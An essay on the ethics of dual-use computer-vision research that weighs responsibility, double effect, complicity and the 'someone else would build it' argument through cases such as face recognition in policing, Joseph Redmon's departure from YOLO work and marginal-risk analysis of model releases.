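At a public debate in Paris in January 2016, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who led a machine-intelligence group at Google, asked his audience to imagine two uses of FaceNet, a face-recognition model his team had developed. In a retinal implant, it could remind a forgetful wearer of people's names. On every surveillance camera on London's street corners, it would track everybody wherever they went. He thought the implant was empowering and the cameras were sinister. He said the difference was where the model runs, who owns it, and where its output goes (transcript on archive.tw, 2016).

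A few minutes earlier he had said that guns are not neutral, because their only purpose is to kill, and that makers have a moral responsibility to consider what their technology makes easy. But he called face recognition neutral in itself because it detects only what people can see with their own eyes. This is a weak reason, since no person can watch every corner in London and remember every face.

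The example does count against a simple refusal to work on identification, which would rule out the implant along with the cameras. But it can't establish that ownership is what matters, because the number of cameras and the number of people watched change too, and the London version adds tracking. The verdict can change when only some of these details do:

- A stalker could use the implant to name a stranger in a bar, if it searched a national list of faces instead of the wearer's own acquaintances.
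- The London cameras could look for one missing child and immediately discard every other face.
- Every police officer in London could wear the implant and send the results to headquarters.

Audrey Tang, a Taiwanese programmer on the same stage, suggested a different test. Tang calls it freedom to use software that mainly affects yourself, and power to use software that affects everybody. This test deals better with the stalker, who owns the implant but uses it mostly to affect someone else. In another transcript on archive.tw, Tang imagines glasses that send everything the wearer sees to Facebook. Even though the wearer owns the glasses, Facebook would receive footage of everyone in the room.

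### Control, consent, scale, storage and subjects

Agüera y Arcas draws the line at *who controls the system*. The same software is more dangerous in some hands than in others, but this line is easy to get around. In 2022, New Orleans limited police use of face recognition to certain violent crimes and required trained examiners to check the results. A non-profit called Project NOLA then ran face recognition on 200 cameras that residents and businesses had put on private property, and sent alerts to an app on police officers' phones. According to The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025), the technology contributed to dozens of arrests from 2023 onwards. Supporters credited it with helping to reduce crime. Shortly before *The Washington Post* published an investigation, the police department said it would suspend use of the technology.

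The city's rules didn't cover these searches because the police weren't running them. Police in San Francisco and Austin got around local limits by asking other agencies to run searches for them. A rule limiting who may receive the results would have been harder to avoid. Developers can lose control in a similar way. Flock says that its customers own the data from its cameras, so if a police department shares them with immigration authorities, the company "has no ability to override that decision".

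Consent works well for verification, where a passenger can choose between the face gate and a staffed desk, but badly on a street, where nobody can ask everyone who walks past. The owner of a doorbell camera can agree to join a neighbourhood search, but can't consent for the people it films. European law instead uses active involvement, which is much weaker than consent. The Commission's examples include a suspect in custody whose photograph police compare with a database. He knows what is happening and is standing in front of the camera, but he can hardly refuse.

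*Scale* probably explains more of the difference between the implant and the London cameras than ownership does. Wessler makes this point about Track, which he thinks does more than speed up police work because it creates an ability no officer ever had. Stanley (2025), in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, compares constant machine watching to having several officers on every block who note what each person is wearing. A city could never afford that many officers, so for most of history the cost of labour protected people from being watched all the time. Scale is hard to use as a line, though, because there is no obvious number of cameras at which a system becomes unacceptable. It also misses harms to one person from a very small system, such as when a man follows his former partner through three doorbell cameras.

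*How long the data are kept* matters most for tracking. In 2025, Track could search only stored footage, so prompt deletion would have limited it without anyone having to settle whether hair is biometric. Deletion also protects people from uses that nobody had thought of when the cameras went up. *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (Stanley, 2025) describes how Flock built a national database of licence-plate sightings for police to search, then began using AI to flag drivers whose movements looked suspicious. But a time limit doesn't prevent live identification, because police who identify a demonstrator on the spot still have the name after they delete the video.

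The remaining candidate is whether the subjects are human. A researcher can check this before she starts, which she can't do with most of the other lines. Software trained on zebras would need retraining before it could pick out people, but the general methods transfer from animals to people, and Search Party shows that a camera network can too. The rule would also forbid useful work, such as training cars to track pedestrians so they can avoid hitting them.

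For someone choosing research projects, matching people between cameras is probably the most useful thing to watch for. She can usually tell in advance whether a project does this, whether by face, gait or coat, but she usually can't know who will run the software or how long they will keep the results. If she refused such projects, she could still work on pedestrian braking, passenger counts and zebra surveys, but she would have to give up Track and searches for missing children. She would also need a separate rule for face identification, since a government can get names from one photograph without matching anyone between cameras.

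## Responsibility for what others do with a capability

A researcher who refuses to build software that recognizes the same person across different cameras assumes that she would be partly responsible for what police or stalkers did with it. Some engineers reject this assumption. They think a tool is neutral and only the people who use it can do wrong.

### The argument that tools are neutral

The argument has three premises:

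- Someone who develops a capability only makes a harm possible.
- The harm happens only if another person freely chooses to cause it.
- When a person freely chooses to cause a harm, that person alone is responsible for it.

If all three are true, developers bear no responsibility for harmful applications of their work.

A new capability usually makes harm easier and more likely, so the claim that developers only make harm possible understates what they do. Re-identification software, for instance, could make it practical for police to follow everyone at a protest instead of one or two people.

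*The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Ethics of Dual Use* (Uniacke, 2013) compares two ways of being connected to someone else's wrong. In one, the Gestapo threatens to torture a hostage unless you reveal where a Jewish family is hiding. You can foresee the torture if you refuse, but refusing doesn't give the Gestapo the means to carry it out. In the other, a bartender serves alcohol to someone who then drives drunk and kills a pedestrian. The bartender supplied the means, as does a developer whose software somebody misuses.

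The premise about free choice is false in many cases. A station guard who gets a thousand false alerts from a face recognition system and stops the wrong passenger hasn't chosen to harm anyone. The harm comes partly from whoever decided how close a match had to be to trigger an alert, and that may well have been the developer.

Even when a user chooses to cause harm, other people can be responsible too. If a driver knowingly takes a robber to a bank, both are guilty, and the robber is no less guilty for having had a driver. Most people also think a bartender should stop serving a drunk customer who has put his car keys on the bar, even though the bartender has no plan to hurt anyone. So a toolmaker may be responsible too, even if, as a defender of neutral tools could point out, he isn't part of the user's plan as the driver is part of the robber's.

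The argument is partly right. The person who chooses to cause harm usually deserves most of the blame, and a developer who could not have foreseen the harm deserves none.

Someone who doesn't believe that tools are neutral can still fall back on what Thomas Douglas calls scientific isolationism, roughly the view that scientists may decide what to research without morally appraising its likely uses. An isolationist might accept that people will misuse her work and think that legislators should deal with it. That division of labour would be reasonable if legislators reliably did their part, but the gap in New Orleans's face-recognition rules and the EU's delay of its biometric duties suggest that they don't.

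### Intending a harm and foreseeing it

A researcher who foresees misuse of her work rarely wants it to happen. Many philosophers think this makes a moral difference, and the idea goes back at least to Thomas Aquinas. He held that a private person may never kill intentionally but may kill an attacker in self-defence, because the defender can foresee the attacker's death while intending only to save her own life.

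Later thinkers developed this into the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*).

Uniacke's main example is a driver whose brakes fail on a hill. She has to swerve towards a pedestrian to avoid oncoming traffic and children on a crossing. Hitting him would be a side effect rather than something she intends, because her aim would still succeed if he escaped unhurt. If she had instead used a bystander as a human shield, the danger to the bystander would have been part of her plan.

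The same test applies to developers. An engineer who builds a pedestrian tracker for a car's brakes achieves her aim even if no police force ever uses it, while a company that sells police a tool for following suspects achieves its aim only if the police follow somebody. But the company could say it intends only to help catch criminals, and that any fear among innocent people is a side effect. Almost anyone can make a harm look unintended by describing their aims narrowly enough. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, the difficulty of saying how closely a harm must be tied to someone's aim before it counts as intended.

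Consequentialists judge acts only by their outcomes, so they don't think it matters whether a harm is intended or a side effect. For a protester, being arrested is just as bad in either case.

### Applying double effect to a dual-use project

Under the traditional doctrine, someone may cause a foreseen bad effect if four conditions hold:

1. The act is morally good in itself, or at least indifferent.
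2. The person does not intend the bad effect.
3. The good effect comes directly from the act and not from the bad effect.
4. The good effect is desirable enough to compensate for the bad one.

Suppose a laboratory wants to publish software that finds lost children by matching their clothes across a city's cameras, and foresees that some police forces will use it to follow protesters. Writing matching software isn't wrong in itself. The researchers would be glad if nobody used it to follow protesters, so they don't intend that effect. Finding children also doesn't depend on anyone following protesters. The project therefore meets the first three conditions, and whether it is acceptable depends on whether the benefit is large enough.

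The software has to examine everyone who passes the cameras to find one child. If being examined is a harm, it is part of how the software works and not a side effect, so a strict reading of the doctrine might forbid the search. That seems too harsh if the software discards each stranger's picture in a fraction of a second. Philosophers developed the doctrine for harms that are always wrong to intend, especially killing, and it is much less clear how to apply it to small intrusions on privacy.

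Most well-meant dual-use projects will reach the same point, because a researcher who intended the misuse wouldn't be facing a dilemma. The doctrine contains no scale for judging proportionality. Extreme cases are easy to judge. Uniacke's driver may swerve towards one pedestrian to save several people, but not to save a dog. It is far harder to say how many lost children would have to be found to justify making a given number of people afraid to attend a demonstration. Two researchers could therefore agree completely about what the laboratory intends and still disagree about whether it should publish.

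*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of work that can make microbes more dangerous, states the condition as a requirement that the good effect outweigh the bad, which makes it sound like an ordinary comparison of harms and benefits. Uniacke stresses that the condition is narrower, because an act that meets it is permissible but need not be the best one available. Someone still has to judge whether the good effect is enough to justify the bad one.

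The doctrine does give some practical guidance. In its fuller versions, a certain harm counts for more than a probable one, and anyone who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so. The driver should at least sound her horn, and the laboratory could run searches for missing children itself and keep the software private.

Briggle (2005), in *Double Effect and Dual Use*, treats the two ideas as parallel. Uniacke thinks the resemblance is only partial. In a standard case of double effect, the harm is almost certain and follows directly from the act. In a dual-use case, it is only possible, nobody may know how likely it is, and it depends on someone else's decision. She therefore gives a separate account of when people must answer for what others do. I am responsible for a harm that another person causes if

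- I can reasonably foresee that the person will cause it;
- my own act gives that person the means or the opportunity.

She uses "responsible" to mean that I must take the harm into account when I decide what to do, and that I deserve some blame if I have no justification or excuse. I also have a stronger duty than a bystander to try to prevent the harm. She presents the two conditions as sufficient for responsibility and leaves open whether people can be responsible in other ways.

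It is very easy to provide someone with the means to do harm. Many tracking systems rely on the Kalman filter, but it would be absurd to blame the mathematician who devised it for the arrest of a protester whom such a system tracked. Foreseeability has to be the main test for keeping responsibility within reasonable limits.

### Due care and complicity

Some ethicists start from the precautions that a careful professional would take. In *Taking due care* (2008), a paper on life science research that could help bioterrorists, Kuhlau and colleagues proposed that scientists have a duty to prevent a harm if it falls within their professional responsibility and ability, is reasonably foreseeable, is greater than the benefits, and is not easier to bring about by other means. They concluded that preventing bioterrorism as such is too much to ask of scientists, but that scientists should consider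 the bad implications of their own research, control access to sensitive material, and report suspicious activity.

Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, argues that scientists, like everyone else, must not be reckless or negligent. A reckless researcher knowingly takes an unreasonable risk, while a negligent one fails to see a risk that a reasonable person in her position would have seen. According to ID Tech Wire, Chelsea Barabas, then a researcher at MIT, said in 2020 that someone who designs a face-recognition algorithm for medical research without considering how police could use it is "being negligent".

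Due care can require a lot or very little. *The dual use of research ethics committees* mentions duties to stop research, inform public authorities or withhold results. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* says researchers should check whether a less risky approach would bring similar benefits. For a team that counts passengers in a station, that could just mean leaving appearance out of its tracker.

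Complicity means knowingly contributing to someone else's wrongdoing. It requires an actual wrong, whereas a duty of care applies to harms that might happen. Suppose an engineer sells tracking software to a city and later learns that police are using it to follow the mayor's critics. Even if she took every reasonable precaution before the sale, she becomes complicit if she keeps improving the software for them after she finds out. This is true even if she disapproves of the police and only wants to keep her job. Joseph Redmon, who created the YOLO object detector, gave up computer-vision research because of its military uses and its effects on privacy. Whether such a refusal changes anything is a separate question from whether continuing would have made him complicit.

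### What vision researchers can foresee

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Kalluri, Birhane and colleagues traced how computer-vision papers feed into patents. Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, reports that they found a fivefold rise in the number of papers linked to surveillance-enabling patents. She says people generally assume that only a small part of vision research is harmful, but that the team found "pervasive and normalised surveillance".

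The sample contained more than 19,000 papers from one leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* The fivefold rise is from the 1990s to the 2010s. 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings* describes the method used in an earlier version of the study. The researchers read 100 papers and 100 patents closely, then used software to scan the rest for a list of surveillance words they had drawn up. In the published version, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents they read involved extracting data about humans.

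These figures don't measure harm. A company can patent an invention and never build it, and a patent that mentions surveillance may lead to a product that nobody uses to do harm. Data about humans also include a pedestrian's position, which a self-driving car needs to avoid a collision. Luca Soldaini, a co-author, told 404 Media that even this use is less innocent than it looks, because police have requested footage from self-driving cars. Those requests are a good reason to delete the footage, but a weak reason to count collision avoidance as surveillance. The fivefold rise is also in the number of papers, so it could reflect a growing field even if the proportion linked to surveillance stayed the same.

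Another count gave a much lower figure. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, estimated that about 14,000 of the 260,000 vision papers published from 2015 to 2019, or 5.5%, concerned surveillance. They used software to find the research tasks named in titles and abstracts, and counted papers on six tasks as surveillance research: face recognition, person re-identification, action recognition, emotion recognition, crowd counting, and detecting attempts to fool a face-recognition system. They left out general tasks such as object detection and described their estimate as conservative.

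Both counts could be right, because Acharya and colleagues looked at what researchers said they were working on, while Kalluri, Birhane and colleagues looked at where the work went. A paper on general object detection isn't surveillance research by the first method, but by the second it can count as a step toward surveillance. Its author can foresee that somebody will probably use her detector to watch people, but she may not know who will or whether it will hurt anyone. That gives her reason to think about the risk, but it isn't enough to blame her for a particular arrest.

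Kalluri, Birhane and colleagues also criticise the field's habit of calling people "objects", which they think hides how much of the research is about watching humans. The word has a technical reason, since one detector may find people, cars and dogs. But a researcher who uses it could more easily forget that most of the "objects" in her test footage are people walking down a street.

### What researchers have said about their responsibility

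*Nature* surveyed 480 researchers in face recognition, computer vision and AI in 2020. Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say* reported the results:

- 71% thought that face-recognition research on vulnerable groups was or might be unethical, while about a quarter thought it acceptable with consent.
- More than 40% wanted to ban real-time mass surveillance with face recognition.
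- 40% thought researchers should get informed consent from the people whose pictures they use.
- Just under half thought such research should need approval from an ethics board, but far fewer were confident that the boards could do the job.

Nearly 20% of respondents told *Nature* that researchers could use any photos they found online, according to ID Tech Wire. Some respondents separated research from its applications, much as a scientific isolationist would. Yet respondents had clear views about those applications, and were fairly comfortable with airport identity checks, police forensics and phone unlocking, but more troubled by private companies that track people in public.

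The survey is now six years old, two-thirds of its respondents were in Europe or North America, and people who worry about ethics may have been more likely to reply. Still, it shows that many people in the field knew of the risks by 2020. A researcher who began a face-recognition project after that would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen police use.

More recent surveys cover AI researchers in general. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use came up in nearly a quarter of 3,718 answers to a question about what worried researchers most. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 65% of AI researchers surveyed were concerned about the use of personal data without consent. These results show that many respondents worry about what happens after research leaves the laboratory, but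 not how much responsibility they accept for it.

### What makes a developer more responsible

Developers are more responsible for a harmful use when their work is more specific to it. A better general detector helps thousands of projects a little, while a model trained to match pedestrians between street cameras has far fewer uses, and following people is the obvious one. Many people have chosen to work on something this specific. Research on person re-identification, as this task is called, grew from about 150 papers in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019, according to Acharya and colleagues.

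Knowing who the users will be also matters, because it makes misuse easier to predict. An academic who posts code online knows only that someone may abuse it, while a contractor who installs the same code for a police force with a record of following journalists can expect it to be used for that and can guess who the targets will be. A contractor who deliberately avoids asking about a customer should be no less responsible, since a careful person would have asked.

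Funding from the likely user adds to researchers' responsibility mainly by making the work more specific and the use easier to foresee. A funder usually tells researchers what it wants, and they tend to design the system around it. But the source of funding is only evidence of how responsible they are, because a laboratory might use an army's money to study how to spot landmines or a charitable grant to build a protest tracker.

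Responsibility is also greater when prevention is easy. A company that runs its software on its own servers can cut off an abusive customer, but a researcher who has published her code can't take it back. That doesn't excuse her, because she could have acted before she published. Similarly, Flock says it can't stop its customers from sharing their data, but if it could have kept that power when it designed its service and wrote its contracts, it is partly responsible for not having it now.

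## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

When Joseph Redmon gave up computer-vision research, other people went on improving the object detector he had created. It is tempting to conclude that he gave up work he enjoyed for nothing. If somebody will build a capability whatever one researcher decides, her refusal seems to protect nobody. This is the replaceability argument, and it goes roughly like this:

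1. If I don't build this capability, someone else will, just as soon and with the same results.
2. So my building it makes no difference to how much harm it does.
3. If an act makes no difference to a harm, that harm can't make the act wrong.
4. So the harm this capability will do can't make it wrong for me to build it.

Politicians often defend arms sales with a version of this argument. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this version the inconsequence argument. It holds that selling weapons to an oppressive regime can be permissible because the regime's victims end up no worse off than they would have been without the sale. Christensen thinks the argument often fails. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined arguments of this kind in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He expected that most people would not take "someone else will do it" very seriously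 once they looked at particular cases. But he thought it was very hard to challenge for anyone who believes moral decisions should depend mainly or wholly on consequences.

### George the chemist

The best-known test case comes from Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being. In Williams's (1973) story from *Utilitarianism For and Against*, George has just finished a PhD in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. He also knows that if George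 refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster. He made the offer partly because this man's zeal alarms him.

Williams thinks a utilitarian has to say that taking the job is obviously the right choice for George. He says many people would wonder whether it could be right at all. He thinks utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. If only outcomes matter, George is just as responsible for the weapons research he fails to prevent as for the research he carries out. Williams calls this negative responsibility.

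The older chemist goes further than the replaceability argument by saying that George would do some good by taking the job, because he would work more slowly than the zealot. In AI, the equivalent claim is that a careful company should build a dangerous system because a careless one would otherwise build it first. But the good depends on George staying slow for years while his employer pays him for results. If he gets absorbed in the work and turns out to be talented, the job will have benefited only his family.

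Utilitarians sometimes appeal to side effects of this kind, such as what the job would do to George's character, to explain why he should refuse. Williams is suspicious of this because he thinks people accept flimsy predictions when they lead to the respectable answer. We should be just as suspicious of the older chemist's prediction, since people may also accept a flimsy prediction when it leads to a convenient answer.

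Williams admits that his example restricts the alternatives. He also stipulates that the zealot will get the job, whereas a real developer has to estimate what other people would do.

### What a developer changes by being first

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if someone does the work and what would happen if they did not. Suppose a team is about to release a tool that matches people across cameras, and other teams would reach the same capability eight months later. Each month that police have the tool, it helps them find 30 missing people and leads them to stop five innocent people. Over ten years, police would find 3,600 people and wrongly stop 600, but almost all of that would have happened without this team. The team's counterfactual impact is the extra eight months of use, or 240 people found and 40 wrongly stopped.

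Both counts have six finds for every wrongful stop. Replaceability therefore shrinks a project's benefits and harms without improving the ratio between them. If the tool does more harm than good, releasing it eight months early is still harmful, although less so than the ten-year totals suggest. Other benefits can more easily outweigh this smaller harm, such as George's salary, which is worth just as much to his family however replaceable he is.

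The eight months may also be more harmful than an average eight months. For example, a face-search tool released in April 2027 would be on the EU market for eight months before the delayed duties on high-risk biometric systems take effect.

A team can also change who gets the capability first and how safely it works. In symbols, its effect is

$$T(b - h) + S$$

where $T$ is the number of months by which it brings the capability forward, $b$ and $h$ are the monthly benefits and harms on a common scale, and $S$ is the value of any lasting change in who has the tool or how it is designed. Suppose the team's design leads to four wrongful stops a month and the rival's would lead to five. In the first eight months the team is responsible for 32 stops that would not otherwise have happened. After that it prevents one a month, provided that police keep using its version, so it needs another 32 months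 to make up for its early release. If police switch to the rival's tool as soon as it appears, the better design will have prevented nothing.

The estimate of eight months could easily be wrong. Suppose there is an 80% chance that others would need eight months, and a 20% chance that nobody else would build the tool during the ten years. On average the team then brings it forward by

$$0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 120 = 30.4 \text{ months}$$

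which is nearly four times as long. "Someone else will probably build it" is thus a much weaker excuse than "someone else will build it", and researchers often have evidence only for the weaker claim. It is most believable for a small improvement in a crowded field such as person re-identification. It is much less believable for an unusual idea, or for a dataset that took years to collect. A researcher who tells her funder that nobody else could do the work can't also tell her critics that anybody could. Her rivals' speed may even depend on her, if they are building on what she has already published.

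### Small differences that add up

People sometimes say that an act makes no difference when it makes a small one. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's paper, describes this error, which Glover calls a size illusion. Because a donation won't end a famine, people can easily conclude, wrongly, that it won't make a significant difference to anyone. A developer makes the same mistake if she reasons that police surveillance will continue with or without her tool, and overlooks the people it would harm before a rival's tool arrives. If that took eight months, police using her tool might wrongly stop 40 people in that time.

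Glover also distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold, since one vote settles the result and further votes for the winner change nothing. Pollution has what he calls a discrimination threshold, because each person's share is too small to notice but the total is noticeable. His example of the second kind is a raid on a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, with 100 baked beans on each plate. If 100 bandits each steal a plateful, each has plainly robbed somebody. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but all the lunches are gone. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm, which is still one lunch. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

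Surveillance can grow in much the same way, through hundreds of small improvements to detectors and matching methods. But the principle doesn't entirely refute the replaceability argument. The beans each bandit takes add to the villagers' loss, but if a spare bandit were waiting to replace anyone who dropped out, the villagers would lose the same number of beans whether or not a particular bandit took part. Glover accepts that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, though he thinks such acts are rarer than people suppose.

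They are rare partly because of what he calls a spiral. When a political party loses votes, voting for it looks more pointless, so it loses more. Resignations could affect a research field in a similar way, because each one makes it easier for the next person to leave or harder for a laboratory to recruit.

A popular reply to "it makes no difference" is "what if everyone did that?" Glover isn't persuaded, because the answer depends on how one describes the act. If every researcher published surveillance tools, the result might be terrible, but if they published only tools that someone else was about to publish anyway, it might be little worse than it would have been otherwise.

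Small differences also matter when a developer decides whether to release a finished model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging the release of general-purpose AI models by marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. An assessor starts with a specific threat, works out how serious it already is and how well existing defences deal with it, and then asks what the new model adds and how hard the addition would be to defend against. This prevents people from blaming a model for instructions that anyone could already find with a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed the research on misuse and found too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk of open models was.

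Marginal risk depends on the baseline, and each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a stalker using existing tools can identify a stranger from one photograph 10% of the time. Ten developers then release improved models one after another, each raising the rate by two percentage points. Each developer can truthfully say that its model added only two points, but together the releases have tripled the rate to 30%. A careless developer also makes it easier for all the others to justify their releases, because they can cite its model as part of the baseline.

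The tenth developer has a point, since withholding its model would only have kept the rate at 28% instead of 30%. Its marginal risk is the right figure for its own decision, leaving aside any effect on what others release later. The total rise from 10% to 30% matters more for a regulator, or for developers who can agree on a limit.

### When the outcome really stays the same

Suppose someone else would certainly take your place and do exactly the same thing. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* points out that this was almost always true of the individuals who tortured and killed people for repressive regimes. If one guard in a death camp had refused, another would have replaced him, but nobody thinks this made the guard's actions permissible. A consequentialist can say that condemning every guard is useful because it deters future ones. That may be true, but it doesn't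 seem to be the reason people condemn the guard, which is what he did to his victims.

The example shows that premise 3 is false as a general rule, because a person can be complicit in a wrong that would have happened without her. It doesn't show that replaceable developers usually act wrongly, since few AI projects are anything like a death camp.

Williams's idea of integrity is harder to apply. George opposes chemical weapons, and the older chemist is asking him to spend his working life on them because of what another man would otherwise do. An obvious objection is that George cares more about keeping his own hands clean than about the people the weapons might kill. Williams's second example shows how strong this objection can be. A captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free the other nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one of them. Williams allows that Jim perhaps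 should accept, though he denies that this is obvious.

The two cases differ greatly in how refusing would affect other people. Jim would be refusing to save nineteen people standing in front of him, while George would be giving up a chance to slow some research by an unknown amount. Integrity probably deserves the most weight in cases like George's, where one person can make only a small or speculative difference to the outcome. People are also most likely to say in such cases that someone else would do it anyway.

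Fairness could be another reason to refuse. If most researchers in a field have agreed not to build something, a person who builds it because someone else would build it anyway takes advantage of their restraint. Glover thinks unfairness matters only when it burdens somebody, as when one person stops helping to push a car and the rest have to push harder. According to Pomona College, someone who cares about fairness will reply that unfairness is bad even when nobody has to work harder.

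### Joseph Redmon and YOLO

Redmon released the first two versions of his detector, YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), in 2016 and 2017 as a graduate student. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) describes the third. The paper is full of jokes, but near the end Redmon and Farhadi ask, "What are we going to do with these detectors now that we have them?" They note that many of the people doing such research worked at Google and Facebook, and that much of the other funding came from the military. According to a footnote, the Office of Naval Research and Google were funding Redmon himself. He hoped that most people were using computer vision for pleasant things like counting zebras in a national park, but he wrote that researchers have a responsibility at least to consider the harm their work might do and to look for ways to reduce it.

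In February 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began asking authors to describe the broader impact of their papers. Roger Grosse, a Toronto professor, asked on Twitter for an example of a paper that someone should decide not to submit because of its broader impact. According to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns*, Redmon offered his own experience. The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* quotes his tweet that he had loved the work but "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore". When Grosse suggested leaving social impact to specialists, Redmon called it "a really bad argument" to say the problem is hard and other people can deal with it.

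Some people thought he had made the wrong choice. One Stanford student said he could have used his reputation to raise awareness within the field, and others suggested he move to medical imaging. The Decoder wrote that his departure would certainly not hold back AI research.

In April 2020, Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao published *YOLOv4*. They reported that it was 10% more accurate and 12% faster than YOLOv3, and that anyone with a single ordinary graphics card could train it. YOLOv4 reused the part of YOLOv3 that outputs the boxes and labels, and its code was a version of Redmon's Darknet software.

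So there would be a fourth version of YOLO whether or not Redmon wrote it. This is good evidence that he could not stop object detection by leaving, but weak evidence that he had been replaceable before then. His successors were quick partly because he had already given them a working detector and its code. The two months between his tweet and YOLOv4 also don't measure the delay he caused, because he had made his decision before he tweeted about it. He had released a version every year from 2016 to 2018, and the next one took two years. His departure might have delayed the series by a year, but other teams were improving rival detectors in the meantime, so it may not have delayed the field as a whole.

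Synced reports that Redmon also thought face recognition would not exist if enough researchers considered its broader impact. His departure alone can't test that claim, because it depends on many researchers refusing to do the work.

Redmon has since returned to the field and now describes himself as a research scientist at Ai2, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, where he works on machine learning for the environment. He co-authored OlmoEarth, a family of models that analyse satellite images. Conservation groups use the models to map mangroves and ecosystems, and Ai2's *OlmoEarth* (2025) also lists crop mapping, fire risk and ship detection, including for fisheries enforcement.

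This suggests that he now draws his ethical line according to how the technology is used. *Joseph Redmon*, a page from the AI newsletter The Batch, says he quit because computer vision has "almost no upside and enormous downside risk". If he meant the whole field, he has changed his mind. Synced connects a similar remark to face recognition alone, and that narrower reading fits his later career better.

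The training data also help to limit harmful uses. Herzog, Bastani and colleagues trained the models in *OlmoEarth* (2025) on images in which each pixel covers ten metres, far too coarse to show a person. The images do show ships, though, which a navy might want to find as much as a fisheries inspector does. The licence restricts military, defence-related and extractive-industry use, but anyone can download the models. Redmon told The AI Economy, in *Ai2 Launches OlmoEarth, an Open AI Platform for Earth Monitoring*, that partners could keep using them even if Ai2 disappeared. For the same reason, Ai2 could not easily take them back from a navy that ignored the licence.

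A navy that obeyed the licence might still be able to use a rival model. Herzog and colleagues compared OlmoEarth with twelve other models, and OlmoEarth did best on 19 of 29 tasks after further training for each task. The restriction could therefore leave a military user with a somewhat worse tool on many tasks.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies face the same argument about whole systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The motive is in the title of Semafor's report, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

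The condition makes sense if competitors would carry on, because a company that stopped alone would lose ground without making anyone much safer, and less careful developers might overtake it. This is the older chemist's reasoning, and it has the same weakness. It works only if the company is more careful than whoever would replace it, and a firm promise to stop when safeguards are inadequate was one piece of evidence of that care.

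The AI publication Transformer headlined its 2026 report *The end of voluntary pauses*, which would be a fair prediction if every developer adopted Anthropic's condition. Only one company at a time can be significantly ahead of all the others, so at most one would be bound to pause, and in a close race none would. Each company would also judge its own lead and have a strong commercial reason to find it too small. In Anthropic's defence, a company that publicly states when it won't pause is more honest than one that keeps a promise on paper and plans to break it. Developers could avoid the problem by pausing jointly, since none would then have to stop while its competitors carried on.

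## Weighing benefits against ordinary harms

After working out what difference her project would make, a developer still has to decide whether that difference would be good. The usual method is to estimate the benefits and harms, weight each by its likelihood, and add them up. This works best for ordinary harms, which may be terrible but leave a society able to recover and learn from its mistakes. Whether it also works for the risk of human extinction is a separate question.

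### Adding up expected benefits and harms

The expected value of a decision is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EV = p_1v_1 + p_2v_2 + \dots + p_nv_n$$

To apply this to research, a team lists the ways people might use its work. It estimates how likely each use is, how much good or harm it would do, and whom it would affect. Then it compares the total with what would happen if the team didn't go ahead.

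Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to publish a method for matching people across cameras by their clothes. The numbers below are invented. One point is the value of finding one missing person, and each probability is the chance that publication leads to a given use within five years. As with marginal risk, uses that would have happened anyway don't count.

| Use | Who is affected | Probability | Value if it happens | Expected value |
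|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuers search for missing people | Missing people and their families | 80% | +500 | +400 |
| Stations manage crowds better | A million passengers, who each save a little time | 90% | +100 | +90 |
| Police stop the wrong people | People who dress like a suspect | 60% | −200 | −120 |
| A government hunts down protesters | A few hundred protesters | 5% | −4,000 | −200 |
| **Total** | | | | **+170** |

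The total is positive, which favours publishing, and most of the estimates could be badly wrong without changing that. The chance of helping rescuers, estimated at 80%, would have to fall below 46% to make the total negative. Even if police were certain to stop the wrong people, the total would still be +90. But the total also turns negative if the chance that a government uses the method against protesters rises from 5% to just over 9%. A laboratory can hardly tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance when the outcome depends on a foreign government's future politics. Given that uncertainty, the sum can't settle whether to publish, but it does show the team which question to look into first.

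Changing a value judgment can also reverse the answer. The figure of −4,000 means that persecuting a few hundred people is as bad as failing to find 4,000 missing people. Someone who thought it as bad as failing to find 8,000 would get a total of −30, and data about cameras or governments couldn't show which figure is right.

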